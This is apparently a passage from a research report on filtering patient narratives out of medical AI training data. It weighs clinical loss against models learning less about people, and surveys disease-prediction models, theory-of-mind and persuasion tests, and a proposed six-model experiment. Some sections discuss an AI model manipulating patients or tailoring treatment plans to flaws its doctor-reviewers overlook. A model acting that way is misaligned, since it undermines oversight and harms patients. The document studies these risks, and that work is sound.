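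The study also found that small models trained on notes beat much larger general models that got only instructions and a few examples. That result is out of date, since the largest general model it tested was GPT-3.

### Notes edited before training

Hospitals usually remove names, dates and addresses from records before researchers can use them. This process, called de-identification, leaves most of the narrative in place. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a de-identified note from MIMIC in which a code replaces the year of a man's stroke. The note still describes his long history of alcohol abuse, his years of ignoring medical advice and his estrangement from his whole family.

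The success of the MIMIC models shows that a model can learn to read notes without patients' names, but their developers had no original notes for comparison. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) describes training models on notes in which invented details replace the removed ones. These models became better at finding identifying details in other notes, although badly chosen replacements could make them worse. The measured benefit was for de-identification, not diagnosis.

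Removing stigmatizing language is closer to removing the doctor's opinion of the patient. Liu and colleagues used a list of 33 stigmatizing words and phrases, including "noncompliant", "refused", "drug seeking", "malingering" and "habit". They trained a model on intensive care notes, with and without these terms, to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital. Deleting the terms improved the predictions and, with notes from the first 24 hours, reduced the gap in F1 scores between Black and white patients from 2.97% to 0.05%.

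The stigmatizing words had caused harm indirectly. When the team specified that a patient was Black, the original model's predicted probability of death fell by 16%, whereas specifying that the patient was white changed it very little. Removing the stigmatizing words from the notes nearly eliminated this difference. Removing only those written by clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues worked even better than removing all of them.

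This is the only experiment here that removed something about patients from training data and measured the effect on a medical task, and the model did better at the task afterward. Many of the deleted words describe behavior, so the edit overlaps with the medium filter, but it removed single words and left complaints, history and most of the story intact. Predicting death in intensive care also depends less on a patient's motives than many diagnoses do. For the man who stopped his prednisone, "nonadherent" could be the most useful word in the record.

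Editing single words also loses much less information than dropping the text around them. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,297 sections of notes that an AI system had drafted and clinicians had then corrected. Stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the corrected versions. A filter that dropped every section with such a term would remove almost a quarter of the corrected sections, along with any symptoms and test results in them.

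Rewriting could preserve more of the medical content. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) includes instructions for an AI model to rewrite notes without blaming patients, doubting them or disparaging their character. The instructions were meant for notes that a finished model reads, but developers could apply them to training text too. But some of the doubt is medically useful, as in the example of the insurance claimants. A model trained only on the rewritten notes would have fewer chances to learn when to give a complaint less weight.

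## Medical models trained on codes, measurements and signals

Nearly all the models described so far use text, even if it was edited first. Other medical models are trained only on structured records (codes, numbers and dates) or signals from the body, so there is no patient's story to filter out. Three large ones from 2025 and 2026 can predict a wide range of diseases, often better than the methods their developers compared them with. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a medical AI that learns little about people, but the models mostly forecast disease, which is a different task from diagnosing a patient's current illness, and much of their data began as a conversation with a patient.

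Most of the results below are AUROCs. The AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Delphi-2M: a life as a list of diagnoses

Delphi-2M works like a small language model whose words are diagnoses. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Each record lists codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, with the age at which each code first appeared. The list can include any of 1,256 diagnoses, as well as death. The model also receives the person's sex, weight category, and smoking and drinking habits, but no test results.

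Unlike an ordinary language model, Delphi-2M predicts when the next item will come as well as what it will be. It estimates a rate λ for every disease, and the rates determine which disease is likely to come first:

P(next event is disease *j*) = λ*ⱼ* / sum of all the rates

Suppose a man's yearly rates are 0.02 for diabetes, 0.01 for a heart attack and 0.07 for everything else combined. These add up to 0.1, so if they stayed constant, his next diagnosis would come after ten years on average, with a 20% chance that it is diabetes. The model updates the rates as he ages and whenever his record changes.

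For participants held out of training, the average AUROC was about 0.76. The team compared people of the same sex and similar age, so a model using only age and sex would have scored close to 0.5. The average fell to 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead. It was 0.67 when the team tested the model, without retraining it, on the records of 1.93 million Danes.

Delphi-2M did about as well as the risk scores that doctors use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than those for death. It also generally beat MILTON, a machine learning model that uses 67 biomarkers, across 410 diagnoses. But for diabetes, a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted the disease better than a person's whole list of diagnoses.

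The forecasts are much weaker for individuals. When the team simulated people's lives from age 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

### Comet: simulating a patient's future

Epic, a company that sells medical records software, has built similar models on far more data. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used the records of 118 million patients, keeping a tenth of them for testing. The records contain 115 billion events, including diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures and visits. The largest of the three resulting models, called Comet, has a billion parameters.

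Comet simulates many continuations of a patient's record and counts how often an event occurs. If a stroke occurs within two years in 6 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 10%. On each of 78 tasks, Comet was compared with the best of the models trained specifically for that task. The table shows AUROCs for a few of the tasks.

| Task | Best task-specific model | Largest Comet model |
|---|---|---|
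| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| Worsening of known heart failure within two years | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Sickle cell crisis within two years, in patients with the disease | 0.886 | 0.913 |
| New dementia within two years | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| Heart attack within three years, in patients treated for high cholesterol | 0.878 | 0.842 |

Comet matched or beat competing models on most tasks, but it did worse on all eight outcomes for patients with high cholesterol, and the team doesn't know why. Because all the models used the same kind of coded data, the results show that pretraining on many patients helps, but not that codes can replace notes. Waxler and colleagues suggest adding clinical notes later to supply information that coded events can't capture.

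### SleepFM: disease risk from one night's sleep

SleepFM uses even less of what patients say. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on about 585,000 hours of overnight recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from some 65,000 people. During pretraining, the model learned to match each kind of signal with the others from the same person at the same time, which requires no diagnoses or other labels.

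The team then trained a small additional network to predict later diagnoses from these learned patterns. Of 1,041 conditions, SleepFM predicted 130 with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index is similar to the AUROC but also accounts for when a disease appears. SleepFM's C-index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death and 0.78 for stroke.

One comparison model used age, sex, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Another used the same design and recordings as SleepFM, along with age and sex, but was not pretrained. For neurological diseases, the average AUROC was 0.62 for the demographic model, 0.63 for the model without pretraining, and 0.72 for SleepFM. For mental disorders, it was 0.66 for both comparison models and 0.74 for SleepFM. The gain for tumors was smaller, from 0.73 to 0.76, because age already predicts many cancers quite well.

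A night's sleep evidently contains information about mental illness that doesn't depend on anyone describing their mood. But the model learned from diagnosis codes which patterns matter, and a doctor usually has to talk with a patient before recording a mental disorder. The recordings also came mostly from people whom doctors had referred for suspected sleep disorders or other medical problems. Many had presumably complained of tiredness or snoring, so their accounts influenced who was in the data even though the model wasn't trained on them.

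### Forecasting a disease and recognizing one

Delphi-2M forecasts what doctors will record later, but does not diagnose what is wrong with the patient now. For the woman with the racing heart, it could estimate her chance of receiving a thyroid diagnosis in the next year, but it cannot use the capsules or the iodine scan as input.

A high AUROC can also make a model seem more informative about an individual patient than it is, especially when the outcome is rare. *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission* (Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz, 2026) describes models that predicted which lower-urgency emergency patients in a Polish hospital would need intensive care or die within seven days. The best model had an AUROC of 0.913. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of these patients, it flagged 8,217 visits, but only 109 were followed by either outcome.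 Such a list might help a hospital decide whom to check again, but it doesn't show what is wrong with each patient.

Two of Comet's tests come closer to diagnosis. In one, Comet received a patient's past record and the start of a new visit, and had to predict all the diagnoses the doctor would record during that visit. The team scored its predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect list. Comet scored 0.450 for emergency visits, while repeating the patient's past diagnoses scored 0.106. But the start of the visit includes the medical department and, if someone entered it, the patient's main complaint.

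The other test covered 18 diseases that are easy to confuse, nine of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts and nine rheumatic ones. Comet had to estimate each patient's risk just before the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared in the record, again with the complaint if there was one. Its AUROC was 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease and 0.818 for pancreatic cancer, but only 0.594 for acute pancreatitis. Pancreatitis often begins suddenly, so the earlier record contains little warning. Comet had to make its prediction before a doctor could ask where the pain was and how much the patient drank, then order a blood test.

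The task-specific models mostly scored about 0.5 on these 18 diseases, which may make Comet look better than it is. The team had trained them to pick out each disease among patients with all sorts of conditions, not among patients with similar ones. Waxler and colleagues also can't tell whether Comet flagged diseases before doctors suspected them or used tests and visits to infer what doctors already suspected. In the second case, Comet would be relying on a doctor's interpretation of the patient's story.

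SleepFM does diagnose one condition, sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep. It detected moderate or severe apnea with 87% accuracy and distinguished among four grades of severity with 69% accuracy. Doctors grade apnea by counting breathing interruptions per hour, and the recording contains them. A model can therefore recognize apnea without the patient's account, but no comparable recording would show that someone meets the criteria for migraine.

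### Narrative hidden in the codes

Delphi-2M omits the ICD-10 chapter for symptoms, which has codes for complaints such as chest pain and dizziness. But it includes depression, migraine and irritable bowel syndrome, which have codes in other chapters and which doctors diagnose largely from what patients tell them. Some of the diagnoses in UK Biobank come from questionnaires in which participants listed their own illnesses, and the model's data on smoking and drinking are also self-reported. Applying the strict filter to Delphi-2M's data would remove all of these diagnoses and the smoking and drinking data.

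Comet's vocabulary has 7,105 tokens, of which 1,231 are names of patients' complaints and 67 are places on the body, together 18% of the total. Only 32% of visits have a recorded complaint, but the team didn't train a version without these tokens, so we don't know how much they contribute. The complaint tokens, like other plain complaints, are of little use for manipulating people.

Complaints are common in emergency data too. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* lists a complaint category and a pain score among its structured variables, along with blood pressure and temperature. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* describes another team's model that was better at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when it had patients' complaints,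 medical history and demographic details as well as their vital signs.

A code can also reveal how a patient came into contact with doctors. Delphi-2M predicted diseases found only in hospital records about ten times as often for people who already had other hospital records as for people who had none. Some of this difference is medically sensible, because sick people go to hospital. But UK Biobank has no hospital records for some participants, and Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had partly learned which records were missing.

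A model trained on coded data can also predict behavior. Comet estimated how many office visits a patient would make in the next year with an average error of 1.7 visits, compared with 2.4 for the task-specific model. Whether someone goes to the doctor depends on worry, money and habit as well as illness. Comet can predict the visits without representing any of these reasons, so it models people only in a narrow sense and would be of little help in persuading anyone to come.

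Codes also omit a great deal. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* reports that hospitals often don't record cancer patients' symptoms and physical condition in structured form, which leaves clinical notes as the only regular source. A model trained on codes therefore receives the doctor's conclusion if someone coded it, but misses any complaint that no one coded. The earlier schema for vignettes likewise lost whatever its fields didn't cover.

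### When notes improve on structured data

Comparing predictions made with and without notes gives some idea of what the codes miss. But notes also contain scan reports, copied laboratory results and the doctor's own opinion, so the improvement from adding them doesn't measure the contribution of patient narrative alone.

In *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020) made one of the fairer early comparisons of predictions made with and without medical notes. They gave their models 767 kinds of structured data from intensive care patients, such as breathing rate and blood sugar. Adding notes improved predictions of who would return to hospital within 30 days, but made almost no difference to predictions of who would die in hospital. A model trained on selected sentences, amounting to 6.8% of the words, predicted readmission better than one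 trained on all the notes.

NYUTron, a language model trained on 7.25 million notes from a New York hospital system, seems to contradict the finding about deaths. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that NYUTron beat models using structured data at predicting death in hospital (by 7.4 points), readmission (5.4 points), length of stay (12.3 points) and whether an insurer would refuse to pay (14.7 points).

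However, the structured models had much less data to work with. For readmission, they used only the length of stay, how urgent the admission was, a score for other illnesses and the number of recent emergency visits. For death, they used the variables from two older severity scores. Hsu and colleagues had already argued that an earlier study found notes helpful for predicting death because it compared them with similarly limited structured data. This probably also explains at least part of NYUTron's lead.

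Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that adding text improves predictions modestly. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), physicians' notes raised the AUROC by about 2.3% for death and 3.0% for readmission. The paper suggests that notes help more with readmission because they describe patients' behavior and the circumstances of their discharge. Text added little in *Prediction of Postoperative Vomiting Within 24 Hours Using Machine Learning*. The quality of the notes may also matter, since *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* found a larger benefit in the dataset with better and more complete notes.

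The next table gives AUROCs from four other sources. The first two rows are from the Polish emergency study, and the third is from *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026). The fourth is from an earlier study of 27,477 intensive care patients, cited in *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026). The earlier study added only one thing from the notes, which was how positive or negative the nurses' language was. The last row is from *Multimodal Training to Unimodal Deployment* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), on identifying toddlers who were late to start talking.

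| What the model had to predict or detect | Structured data alone | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Admission from the emergency department | 0.763 | 0.835 |
| Intensive care or death within seven days of an emergency visit | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| Deterioration in intensive care | 0.760 | 0.786 |
| Death within 30 days in intensive care (tone of notes only) | 0.809 | 0.819 |
| Late talking, at a routine check-up | 0.656 | 0.985 |

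Text helps least with predicting death, which measurements already predict well. It helps more when the outcome depends on people's decisions, such as admission, or when the structured data are poor. Both conditions apply to the Polish admissions, where nurses had recorded a pulse for only 48% of the patients in the test period and a breathing rate for 6%.

The Polish text is the closest of these to plain patient narrative, describing symptoms and circumstances, typically in about 50 characters. Dropping the circumstances field and keeping the symptoms left the AUROC for admission essentially unchanged, at 0.836. The model only assigned a weight to each word and pair of adjacent words, which is the indicator view of symptoms in practice and requires no understanding of people. Some of the words it relied on had little to do with how the patient felt. "Ophthalmology" and "arranged" both raised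 the predicted chance of admission, probably because they showed that someone had already planned where the patient would go.

Martin-Loeches and Cai argue that notes are more valuable for recognizing a patient's present state than for predicting death weeks later. Their main example is a model for detecting sepsis, in which 73% of the selected predictors came from notes. This suggests that notes are useful, but it doesn't measure how much they improved the model's accuracy. The sepsis model used the medical content of the notes, whereas the studies of death they compare it with used only tone, so the difference in the notes' value may not be due to the task.

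Notes help most with late talking, where the task is to detect a current condition. Doctors often learn about late talking by asking the parents, and according to Wang and colleagues, it frequently appears in notes without a matching code. But the score of 0.985 is almost certainly too high, because the notes came from the visit at which the doctor first diagnosed the delay, and many of them may state the diagnosis.

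Wang and colleagues also tested whether using notes in training helps a model that won't receive them afterward. They trained one network on the notes, then trained a second network, which received only codes and demographic data, to imitate the first one's predictions. The second network's AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.656 for a network trained without any notes. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain is uncertain. If it is real, removing notes from training data could slightly weaken even a model that will use only codes. Closing the much larger gap between 0.705 and 0.985 would require giving the model the notes themselves when it assesses a child.

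## Tests of how well a model understands people

Removing patient narratives from training data is worth a clinical loss only if the model ends up knowing much less about people, so developers need to test how well it understands them. Most existing tests cover one part of that understanding, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. Current models do well on the classic versions, but those are mostly puzzles about where someone will look for an object, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant worried about manipulation and the loss of independent audits.

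### What the tests ask

The best-known test is the false-belief task. In one version, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The person or model being tested must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. Answering "on the table" requires keeping Sally's belief separate from the facts. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. GPT-5 has since done better. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it assigned almost 100% probability to the place where the character believed the object to be.

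Harder versions put beliefs inside other beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where it went. The team found that only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, an older collection, depended on a different event for each layer. They then wrote 1,000 questions that all do, and had four recent models answer them directly.

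| Model | One layer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

People also struggled in a small pilot, where they couldn't reread the stories. They got 33.3% of the questions right overall and 6.7% at four layers. The models improved a lot with help. On the questions about written stories, they averaged 55.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 76.6% when each model instead listed who had seen what and a simple program worked out the answers from the list. A low score therefore doesn't mean the ability is out of reach, because anyone could add such a program.

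*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) sets the test in conversations. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and the others learn while she is away that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever. The model has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is (she doesn't know) and who in the group knows the answer. On the strictest score, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question about the same piece of information. All 13 models tested in 2023 did much worse than people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints another team's later results using this kind of scoring, in which GPT-4o got 11.1%, DeepSeek R1 37.9% and OpenAI's o1-preview 44.4%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the best current ones may well do better.

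Tests of emotion understanding measure how well a model can tell what someone feels and why. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025), they cover unusual reactions and mixed or hidden emotions. A simple item might describe a girl who smiles when her grandmother gives her an ugly sweater, then ask how the girl feels and how her grandmother thinks she feels. Strange Stories, an older psychological test, measures the closely related skill of working out why people say things that aren't literally true. In one story, a boy who is cleaning the kitchen has just covered it in flour when his father walks in and says how clean everything is. GPT-5 explained all the stories correctly when de Haan and colleagues tested it. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm in the flour story but concluded that the father hadn't noticed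 the mess.

Other researchers ask models to predict what people will do instead of giving them puzzles. In a typical item, the model reads about a 45-year-old man who learns that most of his neighbors have had a flu shot, and estimates how likely he is to get one. The researchers then compare the predictions with real participants' answers. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a large test in which GPT-4 predicted the average effects in US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. They were about as good for unpublished studies, which the model can't have read, but much worse for experiments outside the survey setting and for differences between groups such as men and women.

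*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that a model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers, so accounts of some of them may have been in its training data.

Individuals are harder to predict than averages. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), models predicted people's behavior from long records of their past behavior. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, while most others scored between 32 and 41. Human annotators did substantially better. Training for the task helps. Chiron, a model fine-tuned for it in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026), predicted individual behavior up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than leading general models.

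The most direct test of persuasion would measure how much a model changes people's minds. Participants could rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with the model and rate it again, while a control group discussed something else. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated characters instead. Its task reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model has to make a character believe something, such as making Liam think that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, by moving people and objects. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The characters never act on their own and believe whatever they see, so the result shows skill at planning around what others know, but not whether the model could convince a suspicious person.

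### What a score means

A model can give the same answers as people without arriving at them in the same way. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that stores the answer to every multiplication problem it is given, so its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply. Developers can produce the same effect by training a model on published test questions. A model can also use general knowledge as a shortcut. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen and someone moved it to the bedroom without her knowing, the right answer to where she will look is "kitchen", but a model could give that answer because forks are usually in kitchens.

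Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. In another classic item, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so he expects chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, several older models still said that Sam would expect chocolate. Critics took this as proof that the models had no real theory of mind, but a model might fail because it didn't connect "transparent" with being able to see the popcorn, which is a gap in its understanding of physical objects rather than people. People also do worse on altered items like this one, though not as badly as the models did.

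A single verb can also change a model's answer. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models stories in which a character did or didn't see someone move an object. Fourteen of the models responded to what the character knew. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports that "thinks" had this effect on one model even when the sentence was about the character who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was. In ordinary English, "he thinks" often implies that he is wrong, and the model may have learned this pattern better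 than it learned to keep track of who saw what.

De Haan and colleagues partly answer the critics. They wrote new altered items, so that models couldn't have memorized them, and tested Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. The team concludes that such models mostly had the ability already, and that reasoning makes them less likely to make mistakes when the wording is odd.

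No model fully solved two kinds of altered item: those with transparent containers, and those with objects lying on top of something, where anyone entering the room would see them. The team suspects that these items require picturing the scene. However, it tested only models on the new items, so we don't know how many people would get them wrong.

More reasoning doesn't always help. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that include two OpenAI models at different levels of reasoning effort. In the true-belief questions, the character has seen everything and knows where the object is.

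| Model and effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% |

At high effort, o3-mini seems to have answered every question as if it were a trick. Researchers who compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one using only false-belief questions could mistake such a habit for an understanding of people.

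### Which tests bear on manipulation

Many people who are good at deceiving others would fail a question about four layers of nested beliefs. Such questions are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and models' low scores on them are not very reassuring. Simple false-belief questions are more useful for checking a filter, because a model has to keep track of what a person has seen to hide something from them, and one that really can't do this would be bad at deception. But almost any capable model passes these simple questions, so they can't be used to tell whether a filter has reduced a model's understanding of people from excellent to good.

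Predicting behavior is more relevant to manipulation, because a manipulator has to know how people will react. A message sent to millions only requires predicting the average reaction, which models already do quite well. Tailoring a message to one patient requires predicting how that individual will react, and general models are weaker at this. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a test called PersuasiveToM, in which the model has to follow how someone's desires and beliefs change during a persuasive conversation and then predict which persuasion strategies will work.

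Trials with real people would be the most direct test of how well a model understands them, but a model can also do well in these trials by writing fluently and knowing the subject. A medical model trained without patient narratives might persuade a patient to accept a treatment simply by explaining the physiology well. To separate this from manipulation, researchers could have the model argue for false claims as well as true ones, and measure how persuasive it remains when the claims are false.

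A model's performance can also depend on whether it has to answer questions or act. Slater and colleagues turned each of their tasks into a set of questions about the same beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions. For GPT-5, the difference was small. Question-and-answer tests may therefore have exaggerated what older models could do to people, but they are probably a better guide to newer ones.

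None of these tests measures the loss of independent audits, which would require testing how well a model predicts its reviewers. Researchers could collect flawed treatment plans, record which flaws doctors overlook, and ask the model to guess which flaws were missed. If a filtered model guessed no better than a simple rule, such as "doctors miss flaws in long plans", it would have little ability to tailor its plans to what doctors overlook, and their approval would be stronger evidence that a plan is sound.

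### Measures that don't use puzzles

Researchers can also compare the filtered and unfiltered models' prediction loss on text about people that was held out of training. This needs no test questions, so a filtered model can't fail merely because it doesn't understand the instructions. However, the score reflects knowledge of style as well as knowledge of people. A model that has never read a novel will be worse at predicting "he murmured", even if it knows why people murmur. Developers could reduce this problem by scoring only chosen words, such as the verb that says what a character does after getting bad news.

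A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. If the probe can correctly classify Sally's belief as true or false from that activity, the model has represented the difference, even if its answer is wrong. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used probes to find information about true and false beliefs inside language models. Probes are attractive for safety because they could reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't show. But they can also detect information that the model never uses, and researchers still have to decide which internal features count as theory of mind.

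How quickly a model can relearn about people shows how lasting its ignorance is. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies not included in its training, their best model's predictions matched the actual distribution of answers 26% better than before fine-tuning and 13% better than GPT-4o's. That model has only 14 billion parameters, so anyone with the right data can considerably improve a small model's knowledge of people.

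Developers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same survey answers and count how many the filtered model needs to match the other. They should score it on how well it predicts people's behavior rather than on loss, because the models in the medical filtering experiments caught up on running text long before they could answer exam questions. If a hospital's system later trains on its own conversations with patients, it will be relearning what the filter removed, even if no one planned it.

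### Where a model learns about minds

Children who hear more words like "know" and "believe" tend to be better at understanding other people's beliefs. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest training language models on text with and without such words, then testing their theory of mind. The results would be very relevant to filtering out patient narratives because removing these words is such a simple edit. In medical text, removing them would also affect ordinary scientific statements such as "the cause is not known" and "is believed to be autoimmune."

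Words like "think" and "believe" may help models understand people. *Developmental Trajectories* followed the open Olmo 2 models through pretraining. By the end of the main stage, the two larger models answered false-belief questions better than chance if the sentence mentioned what the character thought, but worse than chance if it only described where the character looked. Later fine-tuning improved the largest model's answers to the second kind of question. A model trained without "think" and "believe" would lose its easiest cue, but it could still learn from sentences like "she looked in the drawer, but he had moved the keys".

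In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) removed a whole kind of text instead of single words. They trained two copies of BERT, an early Google language model that predicts hidden words, on 2 billion words each. The text for one copy came entirely from Wikipedia, while the text for the other combined 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with 500 million words of novels.

| Test text | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
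|---|---|---|
| Unseen Wikipedia articles, hidden words guessed | 65% | 63% |
| Unseen novels, hidden words guessed | 54% | 66% |
| Unseen novels, average loss | 2.38 | 1.66 |

The difference in loss means that the model trained on novels gave the right word in a novel about twice as much probability, on average, as the other model did. Much of this difference must come from style. On Wikipedia, the model trained on novels was worse overall but better at predicting a few dozen words, including "she", "him", "know", "want", "could" and "would", so training on fiction had improved its predictions about people even in an encyclopedia.

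Roland and So also looked for the passages in unseen novels that training on fiction had made easiest to predict. All of the top 50, each by a different author, had several characters talking to, thinking about or touching one another. One begins, "He clenched his jaw tight, a telltale sign he wanted to argue." A sentence like that teaches a model to infer a wish from a visible sign, as a doctor does when a patient hesitates before answering.

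The experiment has limits. BERT is tiny by current standards, and the team didn't give it a theory-of-mind test. The team also replaced encyclopedia text with half a billion words of novels, so neither model was trained on less text. But the experiment suggests that models learn something about people from fiction that they learn less well from an encyclopedia.

Removing only clinical narratives from an ordinary training collection would probably do little to stop a model from learning about people, because far more text about them would remain. According to an investigation that Roland and So cite, Meta trained its LLaMA model on about 170,000 books, a third of them fiction. At 90,000 words each, those novels would come to roughly 5 billion words. The 2 million case paragraphs that Touchent and colleagues found in PubMed Central would come to about 200 million words, if they average 100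 words each. The novels alone would be about 25 times larger, without counting any forums, advice columns or film scripts. A model trained without the case paragraphs would mainly miss how people behave as patients, such as which drugs they tend to stop taking and what they say when they have stopped.

A developer could reply that a scientific AI wouldn't train on novels. If it trains only on journals and textbooks, case reports may be one of its main sources on how individual people think and behave. Removing them would weaken its ability to model people much more than if it had also trained on novels. Its clinical ability would probably suffer more too, because it would have no novels or forums from which to learn what a patient means by "I'm just tired".

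Journals also contain information about how people behave. Psychology and economics papers report how thousands of participants responded to a message, a price or a threat, which is useful for mass persuasion. A filter that removed the narrative of the frightened patient with the prednisone but kept these papers would keep the riskier text.

The size of the collection complicates any test of this reply. In *Developmental Trajectories*, the Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models, stayed at chance on false-belief questions at every model size. Theory of mind also appeared late in Olmo 2's pretraining, after the models could track simple facts such as where an object was. If a science-only model failed these tests, its developers would have to train a larger version on more papers to find out whether the first had been trained on too little text.

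## How to measure clinical loss against reduced human modeling

The experiment proposed below would measure both the clinical loss a filter causes and how much human modeling it removes. It combines published methods for filtering text and comparing models, but nobody has run it.

### Six versions of one model

Researchers would pretrain the same model six times with identical settings, changing only the text.

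| Version | Change to the training text | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | A second unfiltered run | Random variation between runs |
| Random removal | Random medical text removed, as much as in "no cases" | Unfiltered | The effect of having less medical text |
| Masked | The model reads narrative phrases but doesn't learn to predict them | Unfiltered | Practice at producing patients' words |
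| Rewritten | Plain findings replace each narrative | Unfiltered | The patient's way of telling the story |
| No cases | All case text removed, including test results | Random removal | What cases teach beyond their volume |
| Psychological filter | Text about beliefs, feelings and motives removed everywhere, including novels and forums | Random removal of as much general text | Knowledge of people from all sources |

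Comparing "rewritten" with "no cases" would show how much the medical findings in case reports are worth once the narrative is gone.

All six models should train on the same number of tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, using a little of the remaining text twice in the filtered models to replace what they had removed. Masking complicates the matching because a masked model processes as many tokens as the others but is trained to predict fewer.

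Filtering takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues checked documents against a keyword list and ran a classifier only on those with at least two matches. About 92% of the pretraining documents never reached the classifier, and it used less than 1% of the computing power spent on training. Keywords could find medical documents with equally little computation, and a classifier could then look for narratives inside them. The psychological filter would need more computing power, because words like "afraid" are common in all kinds of text and would send more documents to the classifier.

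Case reports make up so little of an ordinary web collection that removing them might have no measurable effect. The experiment should therefore use a collection that is mostly journals, textbooks and case reports, ideally with a second run on general web text.

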